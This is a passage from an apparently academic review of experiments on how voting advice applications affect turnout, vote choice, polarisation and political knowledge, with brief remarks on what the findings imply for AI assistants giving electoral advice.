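Most of the earlier trials had fewer than 1,000 participants. Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before and after the European Parliament election of June 2024. They invited a random half to use EuroMPmatch, a VAA that compares users' answers with how members of the European Parliament have voted. Hix helped develop it. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, so they could not choose an analysis based on its results. The provider's records showed that about 40% of the invited participants started the questionnaire and 34% finished it.

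The invitation had no significant effect on turnout, vote switching, or knowledge of the parties and EU policies. The estimated effects on people who used the application because they were invited were not significant either. About 18% of people in each group voted for a different party from the one they had preferred before the election. The results were much the same in each country and at each level of education, and no political camp gained votes. Dropout before the second survey, which could have distorted the comparison, was no higher in the invited group than in the other.

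Frese and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the invitation as small as 0.1 standard deviations. If 75% of people vote, that is 4.3 points of turnout, or 11 points among people who used the application because they were invited, assuming 40% uptake. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the gains of ten points or more that the surveys imply. It is also evidence, though less decisive, against the 7.7 points that Germann and Gemenis estimated by matching. It cannot exclude a gain of three or four points among users.

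The setting also limits the result, because European elections attract less attention than national ones. Frese and colleagues cite research showing that people who use VAAs before European elections are more doubtful about their choice. One might expect doubtful voters to follow advice more readily, which would make the absence of extra switching more informative.

The finding on knowledge conflicts with the 2017 German trial, but the two trials tested different kinds of knowledge. Frese and colleagues asked participants two short sets of quiz questions several weeks after they had used EuroMPmatch, and every answer had appeared in the application. Unlike the questions in the 2017 trial, these did not require people to connect a particular party with a particular policy. In their 2026 overview of VAA research, Garzia and colleagues describe a large experiment in Flanders in which a standard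 VAA did not improve young people's knowledge of party positions, but a version designed for young people did. How much users learn seems to depend on how the application presents the positions and on which facts the researchers ask about.

### What the top rank does to a vote

Frese and colleagues could also see from the provider's data which advice each user had received. Two parties can have almost the same agreement score, but only one is ranked first. A regression discontinuity uses these near-ties to compare parties just above and just below the score needed to rank first. If the chance of a vote for a party rises smoothly with its agreement score but jumps at that cut-off, the jump is the effect of being ranked first.

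Frese and colleagues took 10,535 pairs of a user and a party and calculated how far the party's score lay from the cut-off, the score it needed to come first for that user. If a user agrees 71% with party A, 69% with party B and 50% with party C, then A lies two points above the cut-off, B two points below it and C 21 points below it. They then fitted one straight line to the pairs below the cut-off and another to those above, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

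Ranking first in a user's results raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the specification. The effect appeared for both national parties and the European parties they belong to, and it was larger when the first- and second-ranked parties differed clearly in ideology. The researchers found no such jump at false cut-offs in the control group.

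The estimate becomes less precise as the researchers restrict the analysis to scores closer to the cut-off, and it loses statistical significance at about half the original range. This weakens the result because the closest comparisons are the most trustworthy, since the top-ranked party and its rival are nearly interchangeable in them. Wider comparisons include more data but depend more heavily on the assumption that the lines are straight.

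The jump can also exaggerate how many people change their vote. If two users in 100 switch from the runner-up to the top-ranked party, the runner-up loses two points and the top-ranked party gains two, so the gap between them grows by four. A jump of 2 to 6 points therefore means the ranking changed the vote of between one and six users in 100, depending on whether the extra votes came from the runner-up or from elsewhere.

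Frese and colleagues conclude that EuroMPmatch improved the quality of vote switching without making it more frequent. In an invented example, 18 of 100 non-users switch party, and five of them end up with the party closest to their views. Of 100 users, 18 also switch, but eight end up with their closest party. The application has moved three votes to the parties it recommends without changing the rate of switching.

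This account is plausible, but the trial cannot distinguish it from a small increase in switching. If the ranking caused three extra users in 100 to switch and only 40% of the invited participants used the application, the invitation would raise switching by 1.2 percentage points. That is less than the margin of error for switching in a trial of this size, which is about 1.9 points. The two results could therefore both be correct, because the discontinuity analysis can detect an effect that is too small for the trial to detect.

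The jump also probably doesn't reflect better-informed voting. At the cut-off, the top-ranked party is hardly closer to the user than the runner-up, so a voter who switches from one to the other ends up with almost no better match on policy. The vote changes because the party is listed first. An AI assistant that names a single party in effect ranks it first, but without the scores that would reveal a near-tie. If users respond to it as they did to EuroMPmatch, a small lean in the model could decide which of two similar parties gets the votes that depend on ranking.

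### A Swiss trial on polarisation

In *Voting Advice Applications and Their Impact on Ideological and Affective Polarization*, Walder, Fivaz and Schwarz (2026) tested whether smartvote, which Fivaz and Schwarz co-founded, makes voters less polarised. The three researchers reasoned that it might, because it shows people candidates they agree with from parties they had not considered. On average, the first 20 candidates on a user's list came from seven parties, and for most users few or none of the 20 belonged to the party they intended to vote for.

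A month before the Swiss federal election of October 2023, the researchers emailed 1,727 participants, asking them to use smartvote even if they did not plan to vote or had already decided. Another 846 participants received no invitation. To measure polarisation in vote choice, the researchers placed the parties on a left–right scale and checked whether each person had voted for a party further from the centre than the one they had originally intended to choose. To measure affective polarisation, the tendency to like some parties and strongly dislike others, they asked people to rate the six largest parties from 0 to 10 before and after the election.

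None of the complier effects was significant, and those for affective polarisation pointed towards an increase. When the researchers compared users with non-users, most differences pointed towards less polarisation. For example, users had moved slightly more towards moderate parties (p = 0.06). Walder and colleagues regard this as encouraging evidence that VAAs reduce polarisation. Self-selection is a more likely explanation, because users held milder views of the parties and planned to vote for less extreme ones before the campaign got going.

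The researchers argue that these prior differences also make the complier effect unreliable. But that estimate only requires the invited and uninvited groups to be alike, even if users differ from non-users within each group. The figures in their appendix suggest that the groups were alike in this respect, as the average extremism of the intended vote works out at about 1.05 in both.

The researchers kept only people who had answered at least six policy questions. Users answered these within smartvote, whereas non-users answered them in the survey after the election, so the invitation may have affected who remained in the data. The trial is also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction, because only 30 in every 100 participants were compliers, people who would use smartvote if invited but not otherwise.

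### Control groups that already use VAAs

The complier formula corrects for VAA use in the control group as long as the researchers know who used an application. Frese and colleagues knew who had used EuroMPmatch but not who had used the Wahl-O-Mat, so they may have counted Germans who had already used the Wahl-O-Mat as non-users. If those Germans learned little more from EuroMPmatch, the trial would underestimate the effect of using a VAA for the first time.

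Frese and colleagues reply that more than a quarter of the German electorate regularly uses the Wahl-O-Mat, while the largest VAAs in France and Italy reach a few million people at most. If earlier use had concealed an effect, the estimates for France and Italy should have been larger than the German one, but they were similarly small. This is a fair argument, but with a third of the participants in each country, the margin of error for compliers would be about nine points, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between countries.

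Researchers can also avoid the problem by running a trial where few people use VAAs, as Garzia and colleagues did in Italy. They found a large gain in turnout, which fits the view that previous use conceals an effect in other countries. However, the 2024 trial found no such gain in Italy, even though public VAAs still had a small audience there. That trial was not an exact replication, because it covered a European election and used a different application, but a real effect of eight to eleven points should have produced some detectable gain.

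### People who use a VAA because a researcher asked

People who use a VAA because a trial invited them may also respond differently from people who seek one out. Germann and colleagues note that this could bias the results in either direction, since ordinary users may be more motivated to act on the result, but participants who expect a reward may pay closer attention to it. To test this, they ran a second experiment inside a live VAA alongside their trial in Britain, and concluded that the effects of use prompted by a trial probably carry over to real users.

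The Swiss trial of 2023 gives some indication of who the compliers are, meaning the people who used a VAA only because they were invited. Among people with a strong interest in politics, 56% of the invited participants and 27% of the others used a VAA, a difference of 29 points. Among those with no interest, 27% and 11% did, a difference of 16 points. The invitation therefore brought in some people with no interest in politics, but it had a larger effect on those who already followed it.

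These trials measure people who did not seek out a VAA, which is partly an advantage for forecasting the influence of AI assistants, because many voters who ask an assistant about an election would never have visited a voting advice website. Unlike the compliers, though, those voters thought of the question themselves, so they are probably more interested in the answer.

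## Experiments that recorded the advice each voter received

Most of the trials that invited random voters to use a VAA counted vote switching, because the researchers did not know what advice each participant had seen. Such a count can miss a real effect, because advice converts some users to another party and confirms others in a choice they were about to abandon. A conversion adds a switcher and a confirmation removes one, but each adds a vote for a top-ranked party:

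change in switching = share converted − share confirmed

change in votes for top-ranked parties = share converted + share confirmed

Suppose 20 of 100 voters would change party without a VAA. If the advice converts three of the other 80 and confirms three of the 20, there are still 20 switchers, but the top-ranked parties have six more votes. Switching can even fall when the advice works, because many users already lean towards the party the VAA ranks first, so the advice can only confirm their choice. Tromborg and Jensen, political scientists at Aarhus University, note that some earlier experiments identified effects on volatility but not on the chance of switching to a recommended party.

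To measure conversions and confirmations together, researchers need everyone's ranking, including the control group's. The control group shows how closely preferences match the rankings when people haven't seen them.

### Asking users before or after they see the results

One way to get this information is a timing experiment, which takes place inside a live VAA. Everybody answers the policy statements. The software then asks a random group of users to rate the parties before it shows them the results, and asks the others after they have seen them. The rating is usually the propensity to vote, from 0 to 10. Since the application calculates a score for everybody, the researchers can fit an equation of this kind:

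rating = a + b × seen + c × score + d × (seen × score)

Here "seen" is 1 for people who rated the parties after seeing the results and 0 for the others. c measures how strongly people already prefer the parties that match them. d measures the effect of the advice, which is how much more strongly the score is related to the ratings of people who have seen it.

Many users close the page once they have their result, so only a persistent minority rate the parties afterwards, while nearly everyone answers beforehand. To make the two groups comparable, researchers show all users a pop-up on the results page asking them to answer something more. Users who have not yet rated the parties do so then, and the others get an unrelated question. The analysis includes only people who accepted the request, so both groups consist of users who were willing to stay.

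Garry, Tilley and colleagues (2018) introduced this design in *Does receiving advice from Voter Advice Applications (VAAs) affect public opinion*, a study of the 2016 Northern Ireland Assembly election. They chose a place where votes are hard to move. In that election, only 4% of Catholics gave their first preference to a unionist party, and 2% of Protestants gave theirs to a nationalist one. Most of the VAA's 30 statements covered matters other than the national question, such as taxes, abortion and schools. After exclusions, the researchers analysed data from 3,012 people.

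Users who had already chosen a party rated a party with a score of +50, on a scale from −100 to +100, 0.23 points higher if they had seen the score. The effect was slightly larger among people who had not chosen, but the difference was not significant. People who had not yet seen any advice rated a party with a score of +50 about 4.2 points higher than a party with a score of 0, a difference about 18 times as large as the 0.23-point effect of seeing the score.

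Garry and colleagues also asked whether the advice weakened the divide between the two communities. Catholics and Protestants who had seen their results did not rate the unionist, nationalist or cross-community parties significantly differently from those who had not, and the researchers suggest that most of the movement was between parties of the same bloc. That is plausible, but the margins of error for the blocs were 0.3 to 0.4 points, larger than the effect on individual ratings, so the study would not have detected a shift between blocs as large as that effect.

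Germann, Mendez and Gemenis (2023), in *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?*, repeated the experiment in five countries before the May 2019 European Parliament election, and again before the British general election that December. Their applications labelled scores above 40 as strong matches in green and negative scores as mismatches in red. The table gives the effect of seeing a score of +50 or −50 as a percentage of a standard deviation, the usual spread of ratings in each sample. All the estimates are statistically significant.

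| Election in 2019 | Voters analysed | Effect of seeing a score of +50 | Effect of seeing a score of −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, European | 1,184 | +19% | −18% |
| Greece, European | 5,620 | +9% | −7% |
| Romania, European | 2,834 | +9% | −10% |
| Spain, European | 3,333 | +9% | −5% |
| UK, European | 20,645 | +5% | −3% |
| UK, general | 12,673 | +6% | −4% |

Germann and colleagues estimated the effect of a green match at 0.25 to 0.5 points on the scale from 0 to 10. The effect was in the same direction everywhere, and the estimates for the two British elections were almost the same, although one was for a distant parliament and the other for a government. The largest effect comes from the smallest sample, so it may be partly due to chance.

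Between 20% and 44% of users accepted the pop-up's request. In the study's supplement, Germann and colleagues report that these users were slightly older, better educated and more interested in politics than those who did not accept, and that slightly more of them had received advice that agreed with their existing choice. If advice affects such people's choices less, the estimates slightly understate its effect on all users.

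The main weakness of a timing experiment is that it can only measure effects in the first minute. Every user eventually sees the advice, so no control group remains for comparison on election day. The pop-up appears 30 seconds after the results page opens, and a user who rates the parties then may partly be repeating what she has just read.

### The 2024 British study

Germann and colleagues designed their study of the 2024 British general election to both record the advice each voter received and track voters through the election. They recruited 3,964 people through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, and interviewed them four times. The first interview, 18 to 20 days before the election, recorded party preferences. The second, about a week later, contained the experiment, and 3,350 people completed it.

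A random half of the participants had to leave the survey, complete a VAA called WhoGetsMyVote and come back with a code that appeared after 30 seconds on its results page. They needed the code to finish the survey and be paid. As a result, 99.7% of them completed the VAA, whereas 65% of the people invited in the German trial of 2017 and 83% in the Swiss trial of 2011 used one. A personal link let the researchers retrieve the party ranking each participant received. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions inside the survey, with the same answer buttons, but got no result. From their answers, the researchers could calculate which party the VAA would have ranked first for them.

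All participants answered the same questions immediately afterwards, about three days later, and the day after the election, on average 12.8 days after the experiment. At least 97% of participants returned for each later interview. The table shows how much more favourable people were to their top-ranked party if they had seen the ranking.

| Outcome for the top-ranked party | Straight after use | Three days later | After the election |
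|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness on policy, 0 to 10 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Propensity to vote for it, 0 to 10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Intended or actual vote, percentage points | +3.7 | +3.0 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Vote, with tactical voters counted by the party they preferred | | | +3.0 |

Users learned something about themselves and the parties, but this only partly changed their preferences. The effect on propensity to vote for a party was about half the effect on perceived closeness immediately after use and after the election, and about two thirds of it three days after use. Germann and colleagues attribute the gap to other things voters care about, such as leadership, performance in office and chances of winning. The ranking also raised the perceived closeness of the second-ranked party, by 0.7 points at first, but only the top-ranked party gained intended votes. Parties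 at the bottom lost only about 0.1 points of perceived closeness, probably because people already knew which parties they disagreed with.

The effects shrank quickly and then more slowly. The gain in perceived closeness halved in about three days. At that rate, less than 0.1 of the original 1.2 points would have been left after the election, but 0.4 remained. Some users evidently forgot the result almost at once while others remembered it. The date of use therefore matters, because a voter who consults a VAA or an AI assistant on the eve of the election votes before most of this forgetting happens.

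It is much less certain whether the effect on votes decayed in the same way. The post-election estimate is 1.6 points (p = 0.14), which implies a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +3.7, so the effect may have vanished or hardly changed. The gain was concentrated among people who had no clear intention beforehand, for whom it was 6.7 points.

Britain's electoral system may also have reduced the effect. Only one candidate wins in each constituency, so voters whose top-ranked party has no chance locally have a reason to ignore the advice. About 14% of participants said they had voted tactically, and the researchers asked them which party they would have preferred. When these people are counted by their preferred party, the effect rises from 1.6 to 3.0 points, which is significant. Germann and colleagues infer that VAAs may move more votes under proportional representation, the system in most countries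 where VAAs are popular. This inference is reasonable, but the measure behind it is weak. Naming a preferred party after the election has no consequences, unlike voting for it. A Labour voter whose VAA result ranked the Greens closest to her may also have been more willing to describe her vote as tactical.

Germann and colleagues then analysed the same data with the older method, which ignores the advice and compares how many people in each group changed party after the first interview. They found no effect at any of the three later interviews. Low uptake cannot be the reason, because nearly everyone in the treatment group had used the VAA. The sample was also larger than in most earlier trials. If the 3.7-point gain straight after use had come only from people changing party, switching should have risen by about as much. In the European election of the same year, Frese and colleagues also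 found no increase in switching but more votes for the party at the top of the advice list.

The estimated effects on turnout were slightly positive at every interview but never significant, whether the researchers asked about people's general propensity to vote, their intention to vote in this election or, afterwards, whether they had voted. People with little interest in politics were more inclined to vote straight after using the VAA, but this effect had disappeared by the next interview.

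The control group also answered the 25 policy questions, so the comparison measures only the effect of seeing the ranking. It excludes any interest in the election that voters gained from thinking through the questions. The invitation trials include any such effect, because their control groups got no questionnaire, and most of those trials also found no gain in turnout.

About 17% of the control group said that they had used some VAA during the campaign. Correcting for this raised the estimates only marginally.

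### The same application in public use

Germann and colleagues also opened WhoGetsMyVote to the public 17 days before the election, to compare paid participants with ordinary users. The public used it about 125,000 times. The researchers randomly assigned these users to two groups. One group rated the parties before seeing the results and afterwards said how likely they were to vote. The other group answered the two questions in reverse order, so each group served as the control for the other. The analysis covers the 29,263 users who answered the question on the results page.

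Seeing the ranking raised the propensity to vote for the top-ranked party by about 0.3 points, half the 0.6-point increase among the paid participants. Stated likelihood of voting did not change.

Germann and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Public users were better educated and more often decided, but weighting them to resemble the survey sample raised the estimate only a little. The public version also included a map of the parties, which could suggest a slightly different match from the bar chart, but users who hadn't opened the map responded almost the same way as the rest. Restricting the data to the days when survey participants used the VAA made no real difference. The researchers consider differences in attention the most likely remaining explanation, since Prolific participants are known to read carefully and were paid.

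The figure from public users is the better one for forecasting what a VAA does on the day of use. It also suggests that estimates from all experiments with paid participants should be lowered, including those with chatbots, where researchers usually require people to finish the conversation. It is unclear how much to lower the chatbot estimates, because a dialogue may hold ordinary users' attention better than a bar chart does.

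A newer experiment is reported in Uldrijan's *Do Voting Advice Applications Affect Political Behaviour?* Before the Czech parliamentary election of 2025, he had a representative sample of 1,209 adults complete a modified VAA and varied what they knew when they answered his questions. Participants corrected their estimates of how far they agreed with the parties, but their propensity to vote for a party changed only among those who had changed their view of how close they were to it. The British study found the same chain from knowledge to preference, but people who revise their views are not a random group, so Uldrijan's comparison between them and other participants is not experimental. His sample was also about a third the size of the British one, so he could have missed a general effect of a few tenths of a point. The VAA results did not change turnout intentions either.

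### More people naming a party in Cyprus

A large experiment in Cyprus seems to contradict the British findings on both turnout and party choice. In *The power of alignment*, Ioannidis (2025) analysed 17,349 users of Choose4Cyprus, about 4% of the electorate. Choose4Cyprus is the country's best-known VAA and went online nine days before the parliamentary election of May 2021. A control group of 5,287 stated their voting intention before seeing any result. Another 5,186 first saw a bar chart ranking eight parties, and the rest first saw one of three maps that placed them and the parties on two political dimensions.

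In the group that saw the ranking, 74.1% said they would take part in the election, compared with 63.3% of the control group, a difference of 10.8 percentage points. The maps had smaller effects, and the average effect of all four displays was about 7.5 points. The result held when Ioannidis removed hasty respondents, left out the control variables or changed the statistical model.

These checks cannot settle what the figure measures. Ioannidis counted users as participating if they named a party, and as not participating if they said they would abstain or were undecided. A user who was certain to vote but unsure for whom therefore counted as not participating until the ranking helped her choose. Such users could account for some or all of the 10.8 points. The British study had a separate question about turnout and found no effect on it, so the Cypriot result is better evidence that a ranking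 helps people choose a party than that it makes them more likely to vote.

Other answers fit this interpretation. Ioannidis asked users which party they would choose if they had a second vote, and 54.7% of those who had seen the ranking named one, compared with 42.3% of the control group. The pattern was the same for a hypothetical third vote. The ranking evidently made more parties look acceptable.

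Yet users who had seen their results were no more likely than those who had not to choose the party ranked first or to have changed party since 2016, and the parties they intended to vote for were no closer to their own views. Ioannidis concludes that brief use of a VAA cannot change loyalties that took years to form.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. He could measure closeness only for people who named a party, and the ranking had enlarged that group, so the people he compared were no longer exactly alike. Even without this problem, the margin of error for the share choosing their closest party would be about two points, so the experiment could easily miss an effect like the 1.6 points in Britain, or the smaller one to be expected from ordinary users. Hypothetical second votes did move towards closer parties among people who had seen the ranking, and an influence too weak to change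 a first choice might appear there.

### What happens when the advice itself changes

All these experiments compare people who have seen advice with people who have not. *Improving issue representation with candidate-level voting advice applications* (Germann, Mendez and colleagues, 2025) varied the advice instead. In the 2021 Welsh parliamentary election, voters chose a constituency member as well as a party list. The researchers' application, MyVoteChoice, showed a random half of its users a ranking of the candidates in their constituency and the other half a ranking of parties. About 6,500 users across both groups then rated the constituency candidates of the four largest parties.

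The application took candidates' positions from a survey that 85 of the 309 candidates answered. For the rest, it used their party's positions. The two rankings were very similar overall, but for 30% of users they put candidates from different parties first.

Users who saw the ranking of candidates rated their closest candidate 0.25 points higher than users who saw the ranking of parties. About 63% of them gave that candidate their highest rating, compared with about 60% of those who saw the party ranking. The differences were larger, at 0.5 points and six percentage points, for candidates who had answered the survey and whose positions could therefore differ from their party's. There was no detectable effect for candidates who had not answered, even though users saw their names and photographs in place of a party logo. So users were responding to the policy information in the ranking rather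 than to its appearance.

The three-point average includes many users who had the same candidate in first place in both rankings. If the change in ranking didn't affect them, the whole effect came from the other 30%, among whom the share preferring the closest candidate rose by about ten points. That is larger than the effect in Britain of seeing any advice at all, as one would expect, because the control group's ranking pushed these users toward a different candidate. The effect was measured on the next screen and would shrink by election day. Still, it shows that voters follow a different ranking when they get one, so an error in placing the parties would carry over into votes. An AI assistant could misdirect people in the same way if it misreported a party's policy or compared the parties on a skewed choice of issues.

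### Size and direction

The British study gives the most direct estimate of how many votes a VAA moves, a shift of 1.6 points towards the top-ranked party after almost two weeks. If ordinary users' votes respond half as strongly as those of paid participants, as their ratings did, the shift is 0.8 points. The interval around each estimate includes zero. The effect would be larger if people used the VAA in the last days of the campaign, and probably also under proportional representation. Even the immediate effect on paid participants was below four points, so a VAA is unlikely to change the votes of one user in ten.

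In every country where researchers recorded ratings and advice in a timing experiment, people moved towards the parties that the VAA placed near them and away from those it placed far from them. Which parties gain is less clear, because that depends on how often the VAA places each one near its users, and nothing in its formula makes those frequencies equal.

In the British application of December 2019, for example, the average user in the analysis had a score of about +25 with Labour and about −6 with the Conservatives. Germann and colleagues estimated that each additional point of score raised a party's rating by 0.004 among users who had seen it. With a gap of 31 points, seeing the results improved Labour's average rating by about 0.12 points more than the Conservatives', on a scale from 0 to 10. Users described themselves as somewhat left of centre, so the tilt toward Labour could reflect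 their views accurately. It could also come partly from the choice of statements, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which.

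## Who uses the applications and which users respond

The average effect of a VAA depends on who uses it, because some users act on the advice and others ignore it. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) combines post-election surveys from 48 national elections in 15 countries between 2003 and 2024. Usage rose in almost every country. In 2023 it was 20% in Switzerland and 68% in Finland, where it had nearly tripled in twenty years.

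### A young, educated and interested audience

Garzia and Ferreira da Silva estimated how much each trait changes the probability of using a VAA, holding the other traits, the country and the year constant. A 60-year-old is about 20 percentage points less likely to use one than a 30-year-old. People with tertiary education are about 20 points more likely than people with primary education, and people interested in politics about 15 points more likely than the uninterested. People on the extreme left are only about four points more likely than people on the extreme right, and very strong partisans only about two points less likely than people with no party. The difference between men and women was small and not statistically significant, although older studies described the typical user as male.

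Researchers disagree about how much the profile of users has changed. One article found that age and political interest predict usage less well than they did in 2003. Education seemed to follow the same trend, but that result did not hold up when the researchers left out parts of the data in turn. They conclude that the profile is largely the same. The overview by Garzia and colleagues cites the same article as evidence of "a changing user community", and a German study by Albertsen found that users were becoming more like the rest of the population.

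Both views can be right, because users come to resemble the electorate as usage grows, even if the gaps between groups stay constant. Suppose half of all voters are interested in politics and are always 15 percentage points more likely to use a VAA than the other half. If 20% of the electorate uses one, that is 27.5% of the interested half and 12.5% of the other, so 69% of users are interested in politics. If 68% use one, the shares are 75.5% and 60.5%, and only 56% of users are interested. VAA users in Finland therefore resemble the electorate more closely than those in Switzerland do.

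### Voters who have not decided

Indecision is the trait that most consistently makes users respond. In the British study of 2024, Germann and colleagues report that the top-ranked party gained 6.7 points among voters without a clear intention but practically nothing among decided voters. The average effect of 1.6 points fits these figures if about a quarter of the sample was undecided. The researchers registered their subgroup hypotheses in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. The 6.7-point estimate is still imprecise, since its p-value, below 0.05, suggests a confidence interval from not far above zero to about 12 points.

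The timing experiments that Germann and colleagues ran in five countries in 2019 also found stronger effects among undecided users, though not in every country. The earlier experiment in Northern Ireland found no significant difference.

First-time voters may respond for a similar reason, since they have no earlier vote to fall back on. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Shape Voting Behavior?*, Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave followed 925 young people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, through the 2024 campaign and randomly assigned some of them to use a VAA. In their preliminary results, votes moved towards the advice, most among first-time voters and less for the radical right. Participants also avoided the parties at the bottom of their ranking, whereas bottom-ranked parties in Britain lost very little.

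Ioannidis, Mendez and Triga, in *Beyond Average Effects*, analysed experiments from five countries and found that clear recommendations had more effect than ambiguous ones. The difference was greatest when the advice contradicted the user's existing preference. Decided voters therefore seem to need a clear result to reconsider.

### Age, education, interest and party loyalty

Researchers have expected VAAs to influence young voters more because their preferences are less settled, and less educated or less interested voters because they know less about the parties. Better-educated users may also examine the advice more critically. The evidence for these expectations is inconsistent.

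In Britain in 2024, younger and less educated participants changed their views of the parties more than others did, both in how close they felt to them on policy and in how likely they said they were to vote for them. But there was no evidence that they changed their votes more. Political interest made no difference, and people who identified with a party updated their ratings as much as people who did not, although one might expect loyal supporters to dismiss a ranking that favours a rival.

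The 2019 experiments gave almost the opposite result. Less interested users responded more in some of the countries, but age, education and the importance users attached to policy issues made no difference.

| Kind of voter | Uses VAAs | Ratings of parties, Britain 2024 | Vote, Britain 2024 | Ratings of parties, five countries 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | no estimate | respond more | +6.7 points, against about 0 for the decided | respond more in some countries |
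| Younger | more (20 points, age 30 against 60) | respond more | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Less educated | less (20 points, primary against tertiary) | respond more | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Less interested in politics | less (15 points) | no clear difference | no clear difference | respond more in some countries |
| No party identification | slightly more (2 points) | no clear difference | no clear difference | no estimate |

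Chance could explain much of this disagreement. When researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is twice the margin for the whole sample. The British estimate for votes had a margin of about 2 points, so the study could easily have missed a four-point difference between younger and older voters. False positives are also likely, because testing five traits in the six 2019 samples takes 30 comparisons, and one or two would reach significance by chance even if no trait mattered.

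The results for turnout are also inconsistent. Germann and Gemenis found a stronger link between smartvote and turnout among younger Swiss voters, but they used survey data, and self-selection may differ by age. In the British trial, turnout did not rise in any subgroup.

### What less educated and younger users learn

*Low Education, Low Impact?* (Wurthmann, Hagemann and Marschall, 2025) found that more and less educated users of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat gave similar answers about its effect on them. The study analysed 667 people who had used it before the 2021 federal election. Of these, 19% agreed that it had motivated them to vote, 49% that it had strengthened their existing choice, and 9% that they would probably change their vote because of it.

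Wurthmann and colleagues then estimated a path model, which divides the link between education and an outcome into a direct part and parts that run through other variables. Education had no significant direct effect on feeling motivated to vote. But less educated users were more likely to report that the Wahl-O-Mat had helped them see differences between the parties, and people who reported this also felt more motivated. The indirect effect is the product of the two links:

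0.317 × 0.406 = 0.129

The model gave a similar result for learning about unfamiliar party positions and for changing one's vote. Wurthmann and colleagues conclude that the Wahl-O-Mat affects less educated users through learning.

This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. On the five-point scale for learning about party differences, users with higher education averaged 3.01 and the others 3.03. The advantage of the less educated appears only after the researchers adjust for age, sex, place of residence, party identification and political interest. Users also reported the learning and its consequences in the same questionnaire, so those who credit the Wahl-O-Mat with teaching them something may also be inclined to credit it with motivating them, even if the learning did not motivate them.

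*Voting Advice Application Use Increases Party Position Knowledge* (Matthieu, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested knowledge directly. In April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned a panel of Flemish people aged 16 to 30 to one of two VAAs or to a control group. One VAA was the standard Stemtest. The other, the Jongerenstemtest, was for young people. It included topics such as student jobs and free menstrual products, explained the current rules and the arguments for and against each proposal, and looked like a news page on Instagram. The trial took place shortly before the two VAAs went online, so nobody in the control group could have used either one.

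Participants then said whether each of seven parties supported or opposed six proposals, giving 42 answers each. The predicted share of correct answers was 28% in the control group, 28% after the standard version and 30% after the youth version. The odds ratio for a correct answer was 0.99 for the standard version (p = 0.90) and 1.14 for the youth version (p = 0.02). On the three proposals that came from the youth version, its users scored 22% and the control group 19%.

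Even the version that worked therefore taught very little, and the researchers measured this immediately after use. The two versions differed in topics, explanations and design, so the researchers cannot tell which features helped. The final analysis includes only 64% of the people assigned to a VAA, compared with 86% of the control group. If mainly the more motivated participants stayed, the VAA groups would look better informed than they were. But this should have raised the scores for both versions, and the standard one shows no gain.

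The participants were also more educated and more interested in politics than young Flemings in general. Matthieu and colleagues argue that this makes the trial a conservative test, because such people have less left to learn. That argument is doubtful, since the control group got fewer than a third of the answers right.

A second article on the same panel, Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave (2026), *Vote advice applications increase young users' ideological knowledge*, measured more general knowledge. Participants read a description of an invented party and judged whether it was left-wing or right-wing. VAA users did this better than the control group, especially after the youth version. The gain was larger among people with less education and political interest. A VAA may help the least informed understand what left and right mean, even if they do not remember where each party stands on particular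 issues. The researchers did not test this knowledge beforehand, but assumed that less educated and less interested participants started with less of it.

### What users look at after the ranking

Much of what is known about how people use VAAs comes from what users report about themselves. In a study of the 2012 Dutch election, Van de Pol and colleagues sorted users of the application Kieskompas into three types. Doubters do not know whom to vote for. Seekers have a preference but are open to advice. Checkers have already decided and use the VAA to confirm their choice or for fun. Checkers made up about 58% of the sample, but only 7% of Kieskompas users had agreed to answer the study's questions.

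Tromborg, Isotalo and Jensen point out in *A New Typology of VAA Users* that such classifications had relied entirely on self-reports. They also recorded what users did. In Jensen, Isotalo and Tromborg (2026), *Exploring Their Options?*, a sample of 1,011 Danes, chosen to match the population in age, sex, region and education, completed a VAA with 18 statements and 12 parties. The results page listed the parties with the best and worst matches. Clicking on a party opened a profile of its positions, with a button that showed the party's own explanations. Participants had to stay on the results page for at least 30 seconds and open at least one profile.

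The median participant spent 144 seconds on the statements and 92 seconds on the results, including 40 seconds on the profiles. About 72% opened only the one required profile, and 12% read any of the parties' explanations. Most people therefore see little of a VAA beyond its ranking, which helps explain why users of the standard version in Flanders learned so little about party positions.

Of the whole sample, 55% opened the profile of the party they had intended to vote for. Excluding the 241 participants who had not named a party, the share was about 72% of the remaining 770. The VAA had ranked the intended party first for only 19% of the sample, so at least 360 people opened their own party's profile even though another party headed their list. They were not necessarily ignoring the advice, since they may have wanted to know why their party did not come first.

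Voters who were less certain of their choice before using the VAA explored more. The next table shows what participants did at each level of certainty.

| Certainty before use | Participants | Used a VAA mainly to find out whom to vote for | Opened several profiles | Read a party's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 151 | 46% | 30% | 11% |
| Had a party, not at all certain | 100 | 36% | 41% | 18% |
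| Had a party, quite certain | 366 | 22% | 27% | 10% |
| Had a party, very certain | 304 | 13% | 23% | 12% |

Participants who had a party in mind but were not at all certain of it explored most. Undecided participants opened only slightly more profiles than those who were quite certain, although nearly half of the undecided wanted to find out whom to vote for. Many of them seem to have relied on the ranking alone. The group that explored most had only 100 members, so its share of 41% has a confidence interval of 31% to 51%. The groups did not differ significantly in reading explanations.

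Political interest made less difference to whether people opened several profiles. Of the very interested, 32% did so, compared with 21% of the 95 people with no interest, a difference that could be due to chance. Interested participants checked their own party more often than uninterested ones (71% against 23%), probably in part because uninterested people are less likely to have a party to check.

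Ordinary users may behave differently, because Jensen and colleagues paid their participants, 37% of whom had never used a VAA. Since the profile was required, the study also could not measure how many people would have closed the page after seeing the ranking.

### The people who use VAAs least

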